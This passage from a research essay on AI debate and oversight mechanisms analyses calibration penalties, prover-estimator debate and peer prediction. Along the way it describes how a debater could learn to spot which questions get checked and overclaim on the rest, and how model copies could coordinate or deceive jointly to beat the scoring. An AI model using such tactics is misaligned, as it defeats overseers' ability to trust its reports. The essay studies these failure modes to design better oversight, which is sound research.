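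Lin and Hooi also tested a debate format that forces one model to oppose the other's answer. It was less accurate than ordinary discussion in seven of eight comparisons, partly because the opposing model abandoned its own correct answers. Debaters in the ship case also have assigned sides, so the gains from cooperation may not apply to them.

Zhu and colleagues trained models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to consider the confidence of others. Five copies of a model then discussed each question for five rounds. Across two models and eight tests, accuracy changed by −0.1 to 6.2 percentage points compared with a simple majority vote. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, on graduate-level science questions, but the stated confidence may not have caused the gain. When the discussions started from a more varied set of answers, Llama scored 35.2% on that test after confidence training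 and 35.0% after training to pick the best answer without stating any confidence.

They also prove that sharing confidence makes a group more likely to find the right answer as the discussion goes on. The proof assumes that more confident answers are more often right, but a dishonest debater has an incentive to make that assumption false.

The gains also depend on the task. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) repeated Lin and Hooi's method with 30 pairs of open models. Compared with the better model working alone, the method improved results by about 4 points on exam questions but worsened them by 3 to 8 points on four other tasks, such as identifying hate speech or an author's stance. Ordinary discussion without confidence had nearly the same effects. The four tasks are more ambiguous than the exam questions, so a model had less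 chance of proving its partner wrong.

Elahi and colleagues got better probabilities by adding the two models' log-odds, but only after shrinking the total, typically by multiplying it by 0.65. The total needs shrinking because models that have talked to each other partly repeat the same evidence. Suppose two honest readers of the shipping records both say 70%. Adding their log-odds gives 84%, and the correction brings this down to 75%. If they read exactly the same records and drew the same conclusion, the answer should stay at 70%.

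### Does calibration carry over to uncheckable questions?

Developers can train calibration only on questions that someone can settle, but the judge in the ship case needs the debater to be calibrated on a question that nobody can settle. Training may make a debater careful about mathematics but leave it reckless about shipwrecks, which is the obvious objection to this approach.

Some evidence suggests that calibration is a general skill. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on questions about obscure facts. The model answered few of them correctly, but its calibration improved significantly and rivaled that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), confidence training on school mathematics reduced calibration error on a science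 test by 71% for one small model and 33% for another.

The calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model rose from 0.03 on the type of question it was trained on to 0.21 on the other tests. On unfamiliar material, the model was also sometimes highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another. A debater like that could sincerely claim a probability above 50% for whichever side it had to defend.

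*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted formulas that correct a model's confidence. A formula fitted on easier mathematics problems also improved calibration on harder ones, but one fitted on the harder problems generally worsened it on the easier ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialized fields and that stated confidence may be rhetoric the model has learned. It adds that people may trust a precise number too much even when a model is well calibrated overall.

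All these experiments tested transfer from one set of checkable questions to another, because researchers need the answers to measure calibration. The models were also trained without an opponent to beat. A debater that is rewarded for each win, but penalized only on questions whose answers later become known, has an incentive to learn to recognize those questions.

The debater does not need to learn perfectly which questions are likely to be checked. In the earlier calculation, it faced a 5% chance of a check on every question and said 84%. Suppose it learns to sort questions into two equal groups, one with a 9% chance of a check and the other with a 1% chance. With the same weight of 24, it would say 78% in the first group and 100% in the second. The developer would see smaller overstatements on most of the questions that someone later settled, and could wrongly conclude that the penalty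 was working well.

Developers could make it harder for a debater to sort questions by whether they will be checked. They could choose what to check only after the debate, and check some questions of every type. For questions about sunken ships, they might pay for a few random searches of the seabed. They could also mix in invented cases whose answers they know, provided the debater can't recognize them as invented. Neither method helps with a type of question that nobody can ever settle or convincingly imitate.

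No published experiment appears to have tested whether debaters learn to exploit this difference. Researchers could use the invented shipwrecks to test it by rewarding two groups of debaters for winning debates about both mathematics and shipwrecks. The Brier penalty would apply to one group only on mathematics problems, and to the other on a random sample of both. If the first group gave a probability of 99% when the records supported 70%, and the second stayed near 70%, calibration would have failed to carry over from mathematics to shipwrecks even though the debaters were capable of it. If both groups stayed near 70%, developers would have some reason to trust a debater's probabilities on questions they can never settle.

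## Rewarding accurate probabilities when no answer becomes known

Nobody can calculate the Brier penalty for a question that is never settled. Some debate protocols are meant to get around this by letting debaters state probabilities and then narrowing the dispute until a person can test one of them. Other schemes drop the test and reward each forecaster according to what other forecasters report.

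### Debating a process that can be run again

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study debates about a many-step process in which chance or human judgment affects a step's outcome. Debater A claims that the process ends in "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and debater B claims that it does so at most one third of the time.

Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell A to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but people may disagree about what counts as one. A therefore states the probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in a particular study, say 75%. The debaters then draw the outcome of that step together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. The outcome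 is "yes" if the result is no greater than 0.75. The draw is fair as long as one debater chooses their number at random, so neither can steer it alone.

B may stop the debate at any step by challenging A's probability. The judge then checks that probability by sampling, which here means asking many raters about the study. A wins if the stated probability is close enough to the observed frequency and loses otherwise. If B never challenges, the outcome of the last step decides the debate.

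The judge's tolerance depends on K, which measures how sensitive the process is. If no step's probability changes by more than some amount, the final probability changes by less than K times that amount. The judge sets d to 150K, rounded up, and accepts A's figure if it is within 1/(4d) of the observed frequency. This check takes 192 × d² × ln 100 samples. With K = 1, A's figure must be within 0.17 percentage points of the observed frequency, and the judge needs about 20 million samples. With K = 10, the judge needs about 2 billion.

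Those numbers come from a proof, and nobody would use them as they stand. A version the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean has different constants. About 290 raters would normally place the frequency within five percentage points. But the narrow tolerance stops A from overstating many steps by a little each, which was Barnes and Christiano's worry about long arguments. Under the protocol, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time however much computing power its opponent has. Repeating the debate 65 times and taking the majority verdict would raise that to about 95%.

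A is not penalized for being unsure here. If three quarters of raters see a flaw, A would pass the challenge by stating 75% but fail it by stating 99%. But the ship sailed into the storm only once, so no judge can sample that step. A judge could use a repeatable step instead, such as showing the records to many experts and counting how many conclude that the ship turned back. That would test a forecast of expert opinion rather than of what the ship did, and somebody would have to open the records.

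### A prover and an estimator

In older protocols that split a claim into parts, the honest debater has to point to the false part, which may be impossible when the argument is obfuscated. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, the prover, splits the claim, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. It is then the prover who has to find something wrong with those probabilities.

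1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the question into a few parts whose answers would settle it.
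3. The estimator states how likely each combination of answers to the parts is. A random draw picks one combination, which implies a yes (1) or a no (0) to the question. A prover that said "too low" earns this number minus the estimator's earlier probability. One that said "too high" earns the reverse, and one that said "about right" earns nothing.
4. The prover picks one part as the next question. The estimator's probability for that part stands, and steps 2 and 3 begin again.
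5. In the last round, a person answers the remaining question, and that answer takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. It therefore loses in step 3 if its probabilities for the parts do not fit the one it gave for the whole and the prover can predict the direction of the mismatch. The stakes rise by a factor ρ (rho) each round, so a late correction outweighs earlier losses.

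The same ρ measures how fragile an argument is. Suppose each part's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, with the errors linked in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of all studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, so if each study had a 5% chance of being overturned, the majority would reverse with a probability of at most 20%. (An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and repaired the error.)

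### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether most of three records show that the ship turned back, and all three do. To make a "no" certain, an estimator would have to give each record a two-thirds chance of showing otherwise, so ρ is 1.5. With one round of splitting before the human check, the stakes are 0.44 for the initial draw, 0.67 for the consistency test and 1 for the human check. The table shows an honest prover's average earnings.

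| Estimator's probability for the question | For each record | Initial draw | Consistency test | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the estimator understates the answer and then tells the truth about the records, so it fails the consistency test. In the third, it stays consistent by claiming a 60% chance that exactly two of the records show otherwise. A person then reads whichever record the prover picks. With either lie, the estimator loses 0.13 more than it would have by being honest. If the prover had falsely answered "no" against an honest estimator, it would have earned nothing.

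Without the human check, the estimator in the third row would lose only 0.18, and it could cut this to zero by giving every claim a probability of 0%. All the other payments compare the estimator's numbers with one another, so a consistent liar would win. In the ship case, someone would therefore have to open at least one record, though reading a single line of it might be enough. The judge would need to read much more to settle the question alone.

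The judges in the debates about invented continents often drew the wrong conclusion from a few fact checks. Here the rules set in advance how a check affects the rewards, so a judge cannot make that mistake, although a wrong answer to the check would still reward the wrong side.

The estimator can be unsure without losing. Suppose it gives 70% to many final questions, 70% of them turn out to be true, and the prover cannot tell which. A prover that always says "too low" gains 0.3 on 70% of them and loses 0.7 on the rest, for an average of zero. If the estimator said 99% instead, a prover that always said "too high" would gain 0.29 on average. This penalty is proportional to the exaggeration, so it punishes small overstatements much more heavily than the Brier score does. The prover cannot express doubt about the main question, because it must answer yes or no.

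### What the theorem promises

The theorem has a separate result for each debater. An honest prover that knows the answers to all the parts and can split the question in a stable way earns on average at least 1/ρ raised to the number of rounds, counting the human check as a round. This minimum is 0.44 in the example, and no estimator can push the prover's average below it, whatever the estimator's computing power.

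The other half concerns provers that are sometimes wrong. For any prover, an estimator with only moderately more computing power can limit the prover's average reward to at most that same figure multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. In the example, a prover that is right on 80% of questions could average little more than 0.36. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had succeeded, without knowing the answers to any of the main questions.

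This test works only against a nearly optimal estimator, since a weak one might let a dishonest prover earn just as much as an honest one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one using the true answers, but in practice it still has to be found through training. The researchers recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. Computation also limits the design, because each additional part multiplies the bound on the estimator's computing by about eight. The prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly, to 1/256 with a ρ of 4 and three rounds of splitting.

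Stability matters most when an honest prover has a correct but fragile argument. Suppose a prover claims that a huge number is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor. The estimator replies that exactly one interval contains a factor and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten, so each has a 90% chance of being empty. If the number is not prime and neither debater can find the factor, those probabilities are right and the prover gains nothing on average by disputing any of them, so the estimator defeats the obfuscated argument without locating its flaw.

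But if the number is prime, an estimator can still say the same thing. Each 90% is then only ten points off, and at the stakes of the ship example the honest prover would earn 0.10 instead of 0.44. The protocol rejects both arguments because it cannot distinguish them. Rejecting both is safer than accepting both, but it means the honest prover needs a different, more robust argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with language models. They suggest that experimenters read the estimator's probabilities from repeated samples or from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers.

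### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Peer prediction does not need the human check. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed it for ratings of products and vendors, where nobody can establish the right answer. Each rater reports what they observed, and the system uses that report to calculate probabilities for what another rater will say. A proper scoring rule then scores those probabilities against the other rater's actual report.

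Suppose two forecasters each see a different record about the ship, and each record points to the truth 70% of the time. Before they look, the chance that the ship turned back is 50%. Their records agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A report of "yes" therefore implies a 58% chance that the other forecaster will say "yes", and a report of "no" implies a 42% chance.

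If both forecasters are truthful, each expects a Brier penalty of 0.58 × 0.42² + 0.42 × 0.58² = 0.244. If one instead reports the opposite of what the record shows while the other stays truthful, that forecaster expects a penalty of 0.269. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Peer prediction uses the gap in the earlier proof about rewards based only on what debaters say. It has the same limitation, which is that predicting a peer leads to the truth only if the peer is truthful.

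If both forecasters always say "yes", whatever their records show, each has predicted a 58% chance that the other will say "yes", which the other always does. The penalty is then 0.42² = 0.176, lower than the 0.244 for telling the truth. Always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, because a forecaster who switched to "no" would receive a penalty of 0.336. The scheme therefore gives its lowest penalty to reports that contain no information.

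A developer also could not use this penalty to make two debaters compete, because both would always get the same score. Both forecasters get a penalty of 0.176 when their reports match and 0.336 when they differ. The developer would need to compare the two debaters in the ship case with other readers of the records, who have nothing to gain from either side winning.

### Repairs

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, note that the usual fix is to use many similar questions. One simple version scores two forecasters by how often they agree on the same question minus how often their answers to different questions match. Truthful forecasters in the example would score 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, and forecasters who always say "yes" would score 1 − 1 = 0.

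Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose a large group reads records like those above, and the ship did turn back. Then 70% say "yes". Those who say "yes" predict that 58% of the others will say "yes", and those who say "no" predict 42%. The geometric mean of the group's predictions is about 53% for "yes" and 46% for "no". "Yes" scores ln(0.70/0.53) = 0.28, and "no" scores ln(0.30/0.46) = −0.43.

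A reader with a record of the ship turning back doesn't know which answer will be surprisingly common, but expects a score of 0.07 for reporting truthfully and −0.22 for reporting the opposite. The original peer prediction method requires the organizer to know the 58%, whereas here the participants supply it. The basic scheme needs a large group, though other researchers have since adapted it to small ones.

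Srinivasan and colleagues' own proposal collects probabilities. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all previous forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with some small probability, and the last forecast then stands in for the truth. If r is that last forecast, q is a forecaster's own and q′ is the one before it, the forecaster earns

r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q′)].

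Suppose the market stands at 50% and eventually closes at 80%. A forecaster who said 70% earns 0.17, and one who said 99% loses 0.24. If everybody repeats the same number, everyone after the first earns zero for not improving on the previous forecast, so empty agreement is still an equilibrium but no longer an attractive one.

The danger is that a forecaster can influence the number used to score it. In one of Srinivasan and colleagues' examples, a forecaster thinks a claim is 49% likely and is scored against the report of the next forecaster, who knows almost nothing. Reporting 49% scores −0.693, but reporting 99% scores a better −0.055, because the next forecaster believes the report and repeats it. Overclaiming to a trusting judge works for the same reason.

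They remedy this by placing enough other forecasters between each forecaster and the last one, and by paying the final few a flat fee. Suppose a forecaster whose record implies 30% claims 70%, and everyone believes the claim. If ten more forecasters follow, each with an independent record that is right 70% of the time, the liar should expect the market to end at about 41% on average. After 45 more, the average is within a point of 30%, where it would have been without the lie.

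The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and hold evidence that is independent given the truth. It also covers only particular payment rules. If each forecast is instead scored against the forecast a fixed even number of places later, forecasters could earn unlimited amounts by alternating between 0% and 100%.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies the design as sequential peer prediction, not a true market. The survey is skeptical of the simpler idea of an ordinary prediction market that pays out at its own final price. One such market correctly predicted 75% of the results of repeated scientific studies, and the organizers paid out at the final prices because the studies took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how they would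 have traded if they had expected payment at the final price. Srinivasan and colleagues write that experiments on peer prediction are few and have had mixed results, and they call for tests of their own design.

### Two copies of one model

All these schemes have difficulty with copies of a single model. If both copies read the same shipping records, the second adds almost no independent evidence. They may agree nearly every time, including when they misread the same abbreviation in the radio log. A copy that noticed the mistake would expect the other to repeat it, and would score better by repeating it too. In a self-resolving market, fifty copies with the same evidence would not correct a false report of 99% as fifty independent witnesses would.

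Copies can also coordinate without communicating. Suppose both say "yes" whenever a ship's name begins with a letter from A to M, which is true of about half the ships. They agree on every question, and their answers to different questions match half the time, so the repair that subtracts this rate gives them a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.08 for honest forecasters. Any feature that both copies can see would work as well as the name, and training could produce such a rule without anyone intending it.

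The guarantee of an equilibrium is also weaker for copies that share weights. In an equilibrium, a forecaster cannot gain by changing alone, but training that updates one set of weights changes both copies at once. In the two-record example, suppose both start out truthful and then begin to say "yes" on some of the occasions when their record reads "no". Their penalty at first rises, by at most 0.0018. Once they do this on more than 28% of those occasions, it falls below the penalty for honesty, and it is 0.067 below when they always say "yes". Honesty is stable against small changes, but the initial rise in penalty is tiny compared with the eventual gain, and ordinary randomness in training might carry the copies past it.

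Using different models as peers would help, as long as they had not learned the same errors from similar data. Mixing in questions with known answers would also help, but this brings back the problem that a model might recognize those questions.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to training and evaluating language models. Several models answer a question at length. A separate model, usually a small one, then assigns a probability to another participant's answer before and after reading the answer being evaluated. If reading the evaluated answer raises that probability from 1% to 4%, the evaluated answer scores ln 4, or 1.39. The idea is that truthful, informative answers help to predict what others will say.

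The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, using 120,000 pairs without access to correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters, used as an ordinary judge, worked less well.

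Peer prediction generally exposed deception better when the scoring model was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak scorer relies much more on the answers it reads than a scorer that can solve the question itself, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The table shows how strongly scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

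| Parameters of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Ordinary judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for good measures, so their signs are more informative than their sizes. With the largest scorer, correct answers tended to get lower peer scores than wrong ones. A developer would have to find out which scorer works, and Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on questions with known answers. The method therefore still needs checkable questions, at least for setup.

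Across topics within each subject, the correlation between average peer scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A dispute about what happened to one ship is more like general knowledge than mathematics, so these results are not encouraging for it. The experiments also scored whole answers, which were mostly reasoning, and did not vary how confident they sounded. An answer that overclaims may predict other answers just as well as one that gives the same reasons with 70% confidence.

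Qiu and colleagues prove that truthful answers are an equilibrium when all participants share the same prior beliefs, and an approximate equilibrium when beliefs differ but the pool is large and varied. The proofs cover a participant that deceives alone, but not groups that deceive together. They tested such groups with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, some instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter scorer, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. If training taught a single model to deceive, all four copies would deceive, leaving no honest answer for comparison.
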